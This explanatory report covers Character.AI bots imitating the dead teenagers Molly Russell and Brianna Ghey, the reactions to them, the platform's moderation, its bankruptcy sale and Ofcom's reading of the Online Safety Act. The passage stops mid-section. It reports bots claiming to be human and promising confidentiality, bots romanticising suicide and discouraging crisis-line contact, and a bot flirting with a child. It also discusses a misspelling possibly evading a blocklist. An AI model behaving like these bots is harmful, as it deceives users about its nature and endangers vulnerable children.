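# The Character.AI bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, and Ofcom's response

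## What was found on Character.AI, and how the bots were removed

In October 2024 The Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, found chatbots on Character.AI imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Character.AI is an American website and app where people build chatbot personas and talk to them. Users had made the bots, and the company deleted them once it learned of them. Brianna's mother and two charities protested. On 8 November 2024 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published an open letter telling online services how the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. The Act requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine companies that fail in their duties,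 but none of those duties had taken effect when the Telegraph found the bots.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, took her own life in November 2017 after viewing online posts about suicide, depression and self-harm. A coroner ruled in 2022 that social media had been a factor in her death. In response, the mental health charity Mind urged the government to bring in the Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act a year later. Two 15-year-olds murdered Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old transgender girl, in a park near Warrington in north-west England in February 2023.

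Molly's father, Ian Russell, who had campaigned for the Act, criticised Character.AI well before anyone found a bot of his daughter there. A January 2024 article on the website of SACPA (2024), a child-protection association, quotes him as calling the platform "an appalling example of AI-driven technology".

### How a user-made bot works

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on chatbots at Google, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened a test version to the public in September 2022. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30. Under-18s could also talk to the bots until the company barred them in November 2025.

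Character.AI provides a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a conversation plausibly, and users create the personas it plays. The company calls each persona a "Character", and Ofcom calls it a "user chatbot". Both terms refer to user-made bots.

Making a Character.AI bot takes no programming. According to The Spark, a newsletter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the user chooses a name and a picture and gives the bot a personality and a backstory. According to Wikipedia's *Character.ai*, the user writes the description from the character's point of view, along with the greeting that opens every chat. The user can also add sample conversations to establish how the character talks, and can rate its replies from one to four stars, which affects its later answers. Finally, the user publishes the bot to a library where other people can find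 it and chat with it.

From then on, the creator takes no part in the conversations. When a stranger opens the bot and types a message, the company's model generates the reply, based on the role the creator described in a few lines of instructions.

Someone can make a bot of a real person without knowing much about them. According to Wikipedia, the bots' replies draw on information from the internet about the person they portray. Newspapers had covered Molly's inquest and the trial of Brianna's killers at length, so a name and a photograph might have been enough to get fluent answers about either girl, whether or not the answers were true.

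By the end of 2024, users had made millions of bots on Character.AI, according to a press report reproduced by NYU. Some played parents, girlfriends or therapists, and others represented ideas such as "unrequited love". Many were based on celebrities and fictional characters. Users could make a bot of a dead teenager in the same few steps as a bot of a pop singer.

### What The Telegraph found

The Telegraph published Matthew Field's article on 30 October 2024 under a headline that called the bots "digital clones". Other outlets covered the story the same day. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024), published by Sky News, gave the most specific account of what the newspaper had seen. One bot used Molly Russell's photograph and a slightly misspelled version of her name, and told users it was an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". Another imitated Brianna Ghey. A third imitated Brianna's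 mother, Esther Ghey, who spoke to The Telegraph for the article.

The description of Molly's bot is odd because a persona that speaks as Molly would not normally call itself an expert on her. The line reads more like the introduction to a guide or biographer using her likeness. It is unclear from Carroll's account where the sentence came from. The creator may have typed it into the greeting or the description, in which case every visitor would have seen it or received replies influenced by it. The model may instead have produced it in answer to a question from the reporter.

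IBTimes UK's *Digital Clones Of Deceased Teenagers Molly Russell And Brianna Ghey* reports that the second bot presented itself as a guide for transgender teenagers. This detail deserves less weight than those about Molly's bot, because the article retells The Telegraph's and neither Sky News nor the BBC repeated the point. If accurate, it would fit the same pattern of a bot using a dead girl's identity to give credibility to its advice or information.

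Neither the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* nor Carroll gave figures for how many such bots there were or how many people talked to them.

Character.AI confirmed to both broadcasters that users had created the bots and that it had removed them. Nine days later, Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) referred to them as "virtual clones" of "real people and deceased children", a description that also covers the bot of Esther Ghey. The bots must have been accessible to people other than their creators, since a reporter could hardly have found them otherwise.

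### From the Setzer lawsuit to the removals

The Telegraph's story was the third in about two weeks about Character.AI and a teenager who had died. In mid-October, The Washington Post had reported on a bot imitating Jennifer Ann Crecente, an American whose former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father found the bot and alerted the company, which removed it.

The second story concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user from Orlando, Florida, who took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversation with a bot that played a Game of Thrones character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for wrongful death in October 2024. The legal magazine Counsel lists the case as Garcia v Character Technologies, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. British outlets covered the case within days, including LBC in *Boy, 14, killed himself after becoming obsessed with 'Game of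 Thrones' A.I* (24 October 2024). Character.AI said at the time that it had protections aimed at suicidal and self-harming behaviour and would soon add stricter ones for under-18s. It agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

Garcia complained that a bot of an invented character had harmed the boy who talked to it. The Telegraph's article, published six days after LBC's, was about harm to the real people whom bots portrayed. People soon discussed the two as one story, and Ofcom named both in its letter.

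Character.AI had removed the bots by the afternoon of 30 October, since Carroll's report, timed at 15:17 that day, describes them as already removed. The company told Sky News, in Carroll's paraphrase, that the characters were "removed as soon as the company was notified". The BBC reported that the company deleted them "after being alerted to them", but did not say how quickly. Neither outlet said who alerted the company. It was most likely the Telegraph, because newspapers ordinarily put their findings to a company before they print them. In that case, the bots would have been removed on 30 October or shortly before.

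A spokesperson told Sky News that Character.AI "moderates Characters both proactively and in response to user reports". The spokesperson said that a dedicated Trust & Safety team reviewed those reports, and that the company screened with both industry-standard and custom blocklists, which it regularly expanded. On its website's safety pages, however, the company said it was still building that team and conceded that "no AI is currently perfect", the BBC noted.

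Character.AI's rules already appeared to forbid the bots. Its terms of service banned using the platform to "impersonate any person or entity", and its stated guiding principle was that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Read literally, the impersonation ban would have covered every bot of a real person, including the many celebrity bots on the platform, but the company plainly did not enforce it that way. It may have meant to ban only bots that try to pass for the real person, or it may have written a broad rule so that it could act on complaints. Either way, it removed the bots under an existing rule after someone outside the company pointed out the breach.

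Ofcom's letter followed on Friday 8 November. The regulator wrote that it had been alerted to the case "last week", which matches the date of The Telegraph's article.

Taking down these bots did not end the practice. In March 2025 Garcia complained that bots on Character.AI were imitating her dead son, and Fortune (2025) cited the bots of Molly and Brianna as earlier examples.

### What nobody has established

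Nobody has publicly identified the people who made the bots. Character.AI said only that they were users. It is unclear whether one person made all three or whether the bot of Molly and the bots of the Gheys were unrelated.

The creators' motives are equally unclear. The few details on record could fit an attempt to mock the dead or hurt their families, as some of the reaction assumed, but they could also fit a clumsy memorial or a misjudged attempt to teach other teenagers something from the girls' lives. The misspelling of Molly's name could have been a way to get past a blocklist or just a typing mistake.

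The bot of Molly could have been up for about two years at most, because Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Brianna died in February 2023, so a bot made after her death could have been up for no more than about twenty months. Either bot could have been up for only a few days.

Sky News and the BBC did not report that anyone came to harm by talking to these bots. Neither described a conversation between a bot and an ordinary user, as distinct from what The Telegraph saw. Garcia's lawsuit, by contrast, had transcripts that could be argued over in court. Here the documented harm is the distress of the families and of those who knew the girls. It is unknown whether a vulnerable teenager ever asked the bot imitating Molly about suicide or, if so, what it answered.

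The answers are most likely to be in the account records and chat logs of Character.AI, which is now selling its business. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process under US law, on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

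The assets for sale include the conversation histories of millions of users, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). The company has promised to exclude data from minors' accounts, and 42 state attorneys general oppose the sale. A Delaware bankruptcy court must approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 December 2026. The histories would include chats with the deleted bots only if Character.AI kept those chats after October 2024.

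## The protests: what was wrong with the bots, and could moderation have stopped them

Three people led the criticism when the story broke on 30 October 2024. Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that Molly Russell's family and friends set up after her death. Esther Ghey is Brianna's mother. Richard Collard works on online child safety policy at the NSPCC, a British children's charity.

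Burrows told the BBC that the bots would "cause further heartache to everyone who knew and loved Molly". His foundation called the episode an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation", and he wanted stronger regulation of AI and of platforms that host user-generated content.

In the remarks that Carroll quoted, Ghey talked about other people's children rather than her own distress. She saw the bots as further proof that the internet can be "manipulative and dangerous" for young people, and she asked those in power to protect children.

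Collard said that users' ability to make such bots at all showed "a clear failure by Character.AI to have basic moderation in place". The NSPCC also urged the government to deliver its promised AI regulation, with "safety by design" at its centre, meaning that companies build protections into a product before releasing it.

### Distress, danger and stolen identity

These protests combine several complaints, each with different evidence. Drew Crecente, the father of the murdered American teenager Jennifer Crecente, gives the fullest account of the distress of the bereaved. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), a Google alert led him on 2 October 2024 to a Character.AI profile with Jennifer's full name and yearbook photograph. He recalled looking for "a big flashing red stop button".

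Crecente never started a conversation with the bot. Seeing its profile was enough to hurt him, so more careful answers from the language model would not have prevented this. The harm also did not depend on a large audience. The Daily Dot, an American news site, reported that the bot had received 69 inquiries before the company removed it, while popular bots on the platform had received more than 20 million.

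Jennifer's profile falsely described her as an "expert in technology, pop culture and journalism". Crecente thought an AI-generated biography might have confused her with her uncle, who founded a video game news site. The bot of Molly also called itself an "expert". If software wrote that line too, the strange wording doesn't show what the bot's creator intended.

Ghey complained of the danger to young users, who may trust a persona more than they should. Bots on Character.AI encourage such trust. In *The Ticker Tape*, Andelka Phillips, a technology law scholar at the University of Leicester, describes asking an Oscar Wilde bot in November 2026 whether it was human. It replied, "I am quite human, I assure you." The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* reports that a "therapist" bot promised a user that it was real. *Move fast and break people*,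 an ethics paper on companion apps, lists the difficulty of separating role-play from real life among the platform's risks.

The closest parallel to a bot of Molly comes from Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). Soon after the Setzer lawsuit, she and her colleagues at the news site Futurism found many bots devoted to suicide. Some had descriptions claiming skill in "suicide prevention", but in conversation they romanticised suicide, and one discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis line. A bot offering expertise on Molly's last years could plausibly have behaved the same way. No published conversation shows that it did, so the argument that it was dangerous relies on how other bots on the same platform behaved.

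In the remarks that the broadcasters quoted, none of the three British critics complained directly about the misuse of a dead girl's identity, but American families did. In a letter to the company, which the Daily Dot obtained, Drew Crecente objected to "commercial use of this character, based on a murdered high school student". Megan Garcia's lawyers later accused technology companies of "exploiting peoples' pictures and digital identities".

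Her lawyer Meetali Jain gave an example in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). She asked a bot imitating Sewell Setzer how he felt about his family missing him. It answered that he missed them too, but thought he could "help more people in this consciousness". Setzer never said this, but the bot used a voice that Jain found "eerily similar" to his.

One can object to a bot that imitates a dead girl even if no relative ever hears it and no child is harmed. But it is hard to say whom the bot wrongs, because the dead can't suffer or complain. The objection depends on either a person's interest in their own name and face surviving their death, or their family inheriting the right to defend that interest.

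### Which imitations are objectionable

A bot imitates a dead person without consent if it uses their name, likeness or voice to speak as them or to borrow their authority, and neither they, while alive, nor their close family, after their death, agreed to it. The bots of Molly and Brianna fit this definition if, as the reaction suggests, no one asked their families. The bot of Esther Ghey does not, because she is alive and can object herself.

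A family might make a bot of a relative as a memorial. The Bureau's newsletter mentions people in China who use "grief tech" to make deepfake videos of those they have lost. When the mourners choose the imitation themselves, the complaint about distress largely disappears, unless other relatives disagree. The complaint about identity is weaker but still applies, because the dead person may never have agreed. A private bot poses no danger to strangers' children, but it could if the family published it in a library like Character.AI's.

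A historical figure such as Wilde, who died in 1900, has no close mourners left to hurt. Writers have been inventing dialogue for him for more than a century, so it is hard to single out a chatbot for misusing his identity. But his bot still claimed to be human, and a child might believe it.

Users had also made a bot of Anne Frank, who is a harder case. Schools teach her life as history, yet she died at 15 as a victim of persecution, and in that respect she is closer to Brianna than to Wilde. The Bureau also found a bot of Madeleine McCann, the British girl who disappeared in Portugal in 2007. A bot can distress a family even when no death has been proven.

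A bot imitating a fictional character doesn't misrepresent a real person or hurt that person's family, but it can still endanger users. That danger was the basis of Garcia's lawsuit over the Game of Thrones persona.

Ghey's concern about young people therefore extends beyond bots of the dead. Even a perfectly enforced ban on imitating dead people would not have covered the bot that Setzer talked to. Drew Crecente would still have found a bot of his daughter if children had been kept off the platform.

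### The argument that moderation failed

The charge of failed moderation rests on the fact that people outside the company found the bots, even though Character.AI's terms banned impersonation and the company said it looked for violations itself, partly with blocklists, as well as acting on reports.

When The Washington Post asked about the platform's celebrity bots, the company's spokesperson Kathryn Kelly said that its Trust & Safety team investigated "reports of impersonation", which suggests that the company enforced the ban mainly in response to complaints. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told the newspaper that it was wrong to prohibit something and then allow it "until it's brought to their attention by somebody who's been hurt".

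The company's claim that it screens bots proactively is harder to assess, because outsiders see only the bots that get through. In its published replies, the company gave no figure for how many it had stopped. Without that figure, three missed bots don't show whether the filter catches most imitations or hardly any.

The way a blocklist works helps to explain the misses. A blocklist is a list of names that the company does not want users to give their bots. When a user names a new bot, software rejects the name if it matches an entry. The simplest version catches only exact matches, so a list containing "Jane Sample" would not stop a bot called "Jane Sampl".

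Adding misspellings to a list of banned names by hand is impractical, because a twelve-letter name has more than 600 variants that differ from it by one added, dropped or changed letter. Software can instead refuse any name within one or two such changes of a banned one. This catches most typing mistakes but also blocks unrelated names that are similar. A bot with only a first name would still get through, because a company can't reasonably ban every bot called Molly.

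The misspelling may have got Molly's bot past the blocklist, but Character.AI did not tell Sky News or the BBC whether her name was on the list or how closely a name had to match. Carroll mentions a misspelling only for Molly. If Brianna's name was spelled correctly on her bot, it was probably not on the list, and Molly's may not have been either.

The company's best defence is the size of the task. In March 2025 it told Fortune that users created hundreds of thousands of new bots every day (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*). Even at 200,000 a day and 30 seconds each, checking them all by hand would take about 200 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. Reviewing only the most popular bots would take fewer people, but it would miss a bot with 69 inquiries.

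Size is a poor excuse for not checking names, however, because software can do it almost instantly. Choosing which names to check for is harder. No company can list everyone who has died, but British newspapers had covered Molly and Brianna for years, and a list of children whose deaths had made national news would have been short. Software can also recognise copies of a known photograph, even resized ones, and the bots of Molly and Jennifer both used real pictures.

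Character.AI also knew that users were making bots of murdered teenagers, because it had deleted the bot of Jennifer on 2 October, four weeks before The Telegraph's story. Collard's claim that it lacked even "basic moderation" goes too far if the company had the staff and lists it described. But after deleting that bot, it apparently did not search for similar ones, or did not search well enough to find two of the best-known names in British debates about children online.

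### Whether the removals changed anything

In his letter, Drew Crecente had demanded that the company block any new bot of his daughter. The company's ability to prevent imitations was next tested in March 2025, when Megan Garcia discovered a bot of her son on the platform. Her lawyers found several more through what Nolan calls a simple search on the app. Some used his picture and offered voice calls that imitated his voice. One greeted users with a line about his "AI girlfriend".

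These bots are stronger evidence against the company than the bots of Molly and Brianna. Character.AI had been defending itself against Garcia's lawsuit for five months, so it could hardly have overlooked her son's name. Nolan reports that three of the bots used his full name, and mentions no misspelling. A fourth was called just "Sewell", which a list of full names would not have caught. The company removed the bots and said that it was "constantly adding" to its blocklist to stop users from making this type of bot.

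The pattern repeated later in 2025. Effie Webb, a reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, easily found a bot called "Bestie Epstein", based on the dead sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It kept flirting with her after she said she was a child. The Bureau also found bots of Anne Frank and Madeleine McCann. Character.AI removed the bots that the Bureau flagged. Harrison Dupré, who followed the company for two years, describes its approach to safety as "deeply reactive", and these discoveries support her description.

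The company made a larger change on 29 October 2025, when it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats with its bots by 25 November and that it was introducing a system to check users' ages, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company called these "extraordinary steps", as quoted by Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also gives 25 November as the end date for those chats.

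The ban addresses much of Ghey's complaint if the age checks work. But it doesn't help bereaved parents, because adults can still make a bot of a dead child and talk to it.

In January 2026, Character.AI settled five lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, Novara Media reported. Because of the settlements, no trial decided how far the company was responsible for what a user-made bot said.

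### What the bankruptcy sale would hand over

Character.AI's bankruptcy has put the future of its moderation in doubt. The sale has been delayed by a few days. The court's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had scheduled the hearing for 3 and 4 December.

Press reports give different prices because the bids changed and because part of the final price is not cash. Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before it bid, first offered $10 million (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Its winning bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). Disney would pay a separate $20 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

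The sale also raises a new worry about trusting a persona, because it would pass users' stored chats to a new owner. State attorneys general say a "therapist" bot promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The company stored such chats anyway. The states' objection covers more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The states interpret the terms proposed in November to mean that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

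Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a data sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it said that the buyer would keep the platform running and that users' information would move to the buyer so that users could keep their accounts, bots and chat histories. The promised exclusion of minors' accounts would presumably not help a child who registered as an adult and got past the age checks.

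Users' bots would move with the platform, so Smirks and Pangs would take over any imitations of dead people that Character.AI has not found. Character.AI wrote that the buyer was committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement did not mention blocklists or the moderation team.

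## Ofcom's open letter: why a service with user-made bots is regulated

Lindsey Fussell, Ofcom's interim group director for online safety, signed the open letter of 8 November 2024 and addressed it to online service providers operating in the UK. She cited Sewell Setzer's death, without naming him, and the bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

Fussell referred only to "a Generative AI chatbot platform" and did not name Character.AI. But she also described services where people build chatbots that mimic real and fictional people and submit them to a library for others to use. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson (2026) calls her wording "undoubtedly an allusion" to sites like Character.AI.

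Ofcom wrote the letter to "remind" companies what the Act already covered, and it created no new rule. Gemma Erskine, a technology lawyer, called the letter a "valuable reminder" in Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act duties cover gen-AI and chatbots, Ofcom confirms*. The letter's authority depends on its reasoning, because a court could still read the Act differently.

### From a bot library to a regulated service

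Ofcom's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A service is a user-to-user service if one user's content may be encountered there by another user.
2. When a user puts a bot in a shared library, other users can encounter it.
3. The text, images and videos that the bot produces are user-generated content.
4. The service is therefore a user-to-user service, and the Act covers what its user-made bots produce.

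The first premise closely follows section 3(1) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), where the important word is "may". The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that it does not matter whether the uploader wanted others to see the content, or whether anyone did. One public bot would therefore be enough, even if nobody had opened it.

The second premise also holds. Part 12 of the Act, *Interpretation and final provisions* (2024), defines content as anything communicated through an internet service, including written material and photographs. To encounter content is to "read, view, hear or otherwise experience" it. A bot's name, picture and greeting fit these definitions, so Character.AI was a user-to-user service even without its model's replies.

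Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that the Act applies only to services with links to the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of British users or if the UK is a target market. An American company can therefore have duties under the Act.

The government accepted this part of Ofcom's reading. In a written answer of 4 August 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it said that the Act covers services whose users make chatbots available to one another. In that answer, the government did not say whether everything those chatbots write is user-generated content.

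Whether a bot's replies count as user-generated content matters because a user-to-user service's safety duties concern such content. If the replies don't count, the company must deal with harmful names, pictures and greetings, but not with what the bot tells a child in conversation.

### Who generates a bot's replies

Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is user-generated if a user generates, uploads or shares it on the service and another user can encounter it through the service. Content generated by a user includes content produced with "software or an automated tool applied by the user", and Part 12 counts bots as automated tools.

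Fussell did not explain how a stranger's private chat with a bot meets these conditions. The best argument is that the bot's creator applies the company's language model by writing and publishing a persona. On this argument, the creator generates the replies by means of that tool, and the stranger who reads them is "another user".

Rei-Anderson calls Ofcom's claim "questionable", because content in a chat between one person and a bot would probably never be open to another user. This objection holds if the person chatting generates the reply by typing a question, since that person is then its only reader, but not if the bot's creator generates it. If the company generates the reply, it is not user-generated content.

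There is a reasonable case that the bot's creator is the one who applies the tool. Without the persona, the model would not speak as Molly, and the creator published the bot so that other people could get such replies. Winston Taylor notes that the Act's test is who applies the tool, not who controls it. On that test, Character.AI's ownership of the model does not matter.

But a bot's creator cannot know what a stranger will ask it, and the stranger also uses the tool with every message. The creator's few lines of persona may shape an answer much less than the stranger's question and the model's training do.

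The bot itself could also count as a user. Section 55 allows this if the bot's functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for it controls the bot. The second requirement is hard to meet on Character.AI, where the company runs the model behind every bot and can delete any of them.

Ofcom's reading is most convincing when a bot's reply follows from its creator's instructions, for example if the creator told it to romanticise suicide and it did, and least convincing when the persona has little to do with the reply. Ofcom's claim that "any" text from a user-made bot counts as user-generated content therefore goes further than section 55 clearly supports.

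Ofcom later became more cautious. Mark Bunting, its director of online safety strategy delivery, told MPs in April 2025 that the Act covered "character services" in some circumstances but not necessarily all. He said that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation had already complained that Ofcom repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal-content duties, according to The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns*.

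In November 2025 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025).

In a statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) described user-generated AI content as content "shared by users with each other". It said the Act's main safety duties do not cover what a chatbot generates in a one-to-one interaction, unless the chatbot searches the internet or a user shares the result. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, unless publishing a bot counts as sharing everything it later writes. But Ofcom had not abandoned the letter. Only seven weeks earlier, its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had referred readers to the letter for a fuller explanation.

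### Five versions of the same bot

The public bot of Molly that The Telegraph found contained at least some user-generated content, because a user had put her photograph and misspelled name where other users could see them. The line calling the bot an "expert" was also user-generated content if that user typed it. If the model wrote the line in reply to a reporter's question, it counted only if the bot's creator, rather than the reporter or the company, generated it.

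The Act exempts live one-to-one speech between two users, so a voice call with a bot could be exempt if the bot itself counts as a user. If the bot is only its creator's tool, the exemption probably does not apply, because the creator is not on the call. In its sentence about the output of user-made bots, Ofcom mentions text, images and videos but not audio.

If the creator had kept the bot of Molly private, so that nobody else could open it, its profile and replies would not have been user-generated content, because there would have been no second user. Character.AI would still have been a user-to-user service because of its other bots. A private message from one user to another can still be user-generated content, so if the creator had sent a friend a link that opened the bot, the Act would probably have covered at least its profile.

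A person could get much the same replies as the public bot's by telling a one-to-one chatbot to answer as Molly Russell. Those replies would not be user-generated content, because no other user could encounter them. Winston Taylor applies this reasoning to Replika, a companion app in which each user talks to their own AI partner, and compares it to a game without other players. The firm concludes the opposite about services such as Girlfriend GPT, which let users share their characters.

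If Character.AI's staff had made the bot as part of their work, its content would not have been user-generated either. Part 12 excludes employees, volunteers and contractors from the definition of a user when they act in the course of the provider's business. An employee who made the same bot outside work would presumably count as a user. The company could therefore have fewer duties over a bot it designed than over an identical one made by a customer.

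Finally, someone might post a screenshot of a chat with the bot on social media. The screenshot would be user-generated content on the social network, regardless of which program produced the words. Ofcom wrote that it makes no difference whether a user created the material on that platform or brought it from elsewhere. The social network, not Character.AI, would have to deal with the post.

If The Telegraph posted the screenshot from its own account, the post would be exempt as news publisher content, provided the newspaper met the Act's definition of a recognised news publisher. The exemption would also cover a reader's post linking to the newspaper's article, but not one containing a screenshot of the article.

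Ofcom's handling of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that its powers over a chatbot depend heavily on whether users can share what the chatbot produces. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network, after people used Grok's account there to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people. But in February it said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

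### Search and pornography

A chatbot can also come under the Act even if its users share nothing with each other. Fussell explained that a generative AI tool is a search service if it lets people search more than one website or database. Her example was a tool that answers a health question with live results from medical advice sites and patient forums.

This could matter for a one-to-one chatbot playing Molly if it looked up reports of her inquest while answering. A model that relied only on its training would not be searching. Wikipedia says Character.AI's bots draw on information from the internet, which could mean either.

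Lawyers disagree about how much of a chatbot's answer the Act covers, even when the chatbot searches. Rei-Anderson would limit the search duties to material the chatbot finds, and doubts that they cover even that material when the chatbot decides to search on the user's behalf. The Act defines search results as content presented in response to "a search request made by the user". Winston Taylor reads that definition as covering more than copies of other people's material. The firm also questions whether a chatbot is a search service if another company controls the search engine it uses.

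The Act also covers services whose AI tools can generate pornography, which must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom specified pornography in image, video or audio form, so a chatbot that writes only sexual text would not be covered this way. Nothing in the published descriptions of the Molly and Brianna bots suggests that this rule applied to them.

Ofcom has since begun to enforce the Act against AI services. In addition to investigating X, it opened an investigation in January 2026 into Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com, Mondaq reported.

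### Duties, penalties and start dates

User-to-user and search services have to assess the risk that users will encounter harmful content and take proportionate measures to reduce it. They must also make it easy to report illegal posts and material harmful to children. Ofcom's draft codes of practice, which Fussell summarised, recommended:

- a named person accountable for compliance
- a well-trained and adequately resourced moderation team that can take down illegal posts swiftly
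- highly effective age checks where a service allows the content most harmful to children
- reporting and complaints systems that are easy to find and use

Companies may use other effective measures, but those that follow the codes count as complying, Ofcom told MPs in written evidence in April 2025.

Under the children's duties, services that children are likely to use must protect them from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and from bullying and abusive content. A bot of a dead teenager counts as harmful content under the Act only if what it shows or writes falls into one of the Act's categories, which is far from certain if the bot merely imitates her.

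These duties concern a company's systems, and Ofcom does not order companies to remove individual posts or bots. Woodhouse notes that it also cannot resolve individual complaints, though it can use them to judge whether a service is doing enough. A parent who found a bot of their child would still have to ask the company to delete it.

Parliament wrote the duties with social media in mind, and they do not suit chatbots well. The user has already read a harmful reply by the time a moderator can take it down, although deleting the bot prevents more such replies. Winston Taylor considers takedown and complaints systems "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots, and adds that a warning about accuracy under the answers does not satisfy the duties.

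The rules on risk assessment are unclear too. Companies must consider the "algorithms" their services use and how widely content may spread. Rei-Anderson counts 22 uses of "algorithm" in the Act but no definition, and doubts that the word includes the language model behind a chatbot. If it does not, a company could arguably leave the model out of its risk assessment.

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to withdraw their services or block access. Senior managers can also be criminally liable if the company ignores a formal request for information or certain Ofcom decisions on child safety.

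The duties fall on whoever controls who can use the platform, not on the people who make the bots. If the Delaware court approves the sale of Character.AI and the platform stays open to British users, the duties will pass to Smirks and Pangs.

None of these duties was in force when The Telegraph published its story. The definitions in section 55 had applied since the Act became law on 26 October 2023, but the safety duties could not take effect until Ofcom issued its codes. Fussell acknowledged in her letter that the duties were "not yet live" and urged companies to prepare. She expected the first duties to take effect in December 2024, when Ofcom would publish its final guidance on illegal content, and gave companies until mid-March 2025 to complete their first risk assessments.

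The illegal-content codes came into force on 17 March 2025, four and a half months after The Telegraph's story, and the children's codes followed in July. Ofcom therefore could not have fined Character.AI for failing to prevent the bots of Molly and Brianna, or for removing them too slowly. The illegal-content duties began the month Megan Garcia discovered the bots of her son, and were in force when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found "Bestie Epstein" later that year.

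## What the Act left uncovered, and how Parliament responded

Ofcom's letter dealt with whether the Act covers a service like Character.AI, which is a separate question from whether the Act requires the company to remove a particular bot. A company must swiftly take down illegal content once it knows about it. It can leave up lawful content that is harmful to children as long as it protects children from it. The Act's safety duties do not apply to other content, however offensive.

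The three bots below show what the Act covers and what it does not. The examples depend on Ofcom being right to treat a bot's replies as user-generated content, since otherwise the safety duties would not cover those replies.

### Three bots under the Act

Suppose a bot uses Molly Russell's name and photograph, claims to be her, and chats about music and school. Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and UK law has no general offence of pretending to be a dead person. The nearest is the false communications offence, which the same Act created. A person commits it by sending a message they know to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Someone who made the bot to torment Molly's family, and expected them to find it, might therefore be guilty, while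 someone who made an identical bot as a misjudged tribute would not.

The bot is also hard to class as harmful to children, because impersonation is not on the Act's list of harmful content. The Act has a residual category, which Winston Taylor mentions, for unlisted content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom could argue that a friendly bot imitating a girl known for her suicide would attract vulnerable teenagers, but would need evidence. This bot probably falls into neither category, although it is the closest of the three to what The Telegraph described.

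If the bot encourages a user to injure herself, its messages fall into the most serious group of content harmful to children, which services must prevent children of any age from encountering. This applies whatever anyone intended, but the offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm requires intent and covers only very grave injuries. A minister told MPs that the government had made self-harm a priority offence, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. Companies must remove priority illegal content and also try to stop users from encountering it at all.

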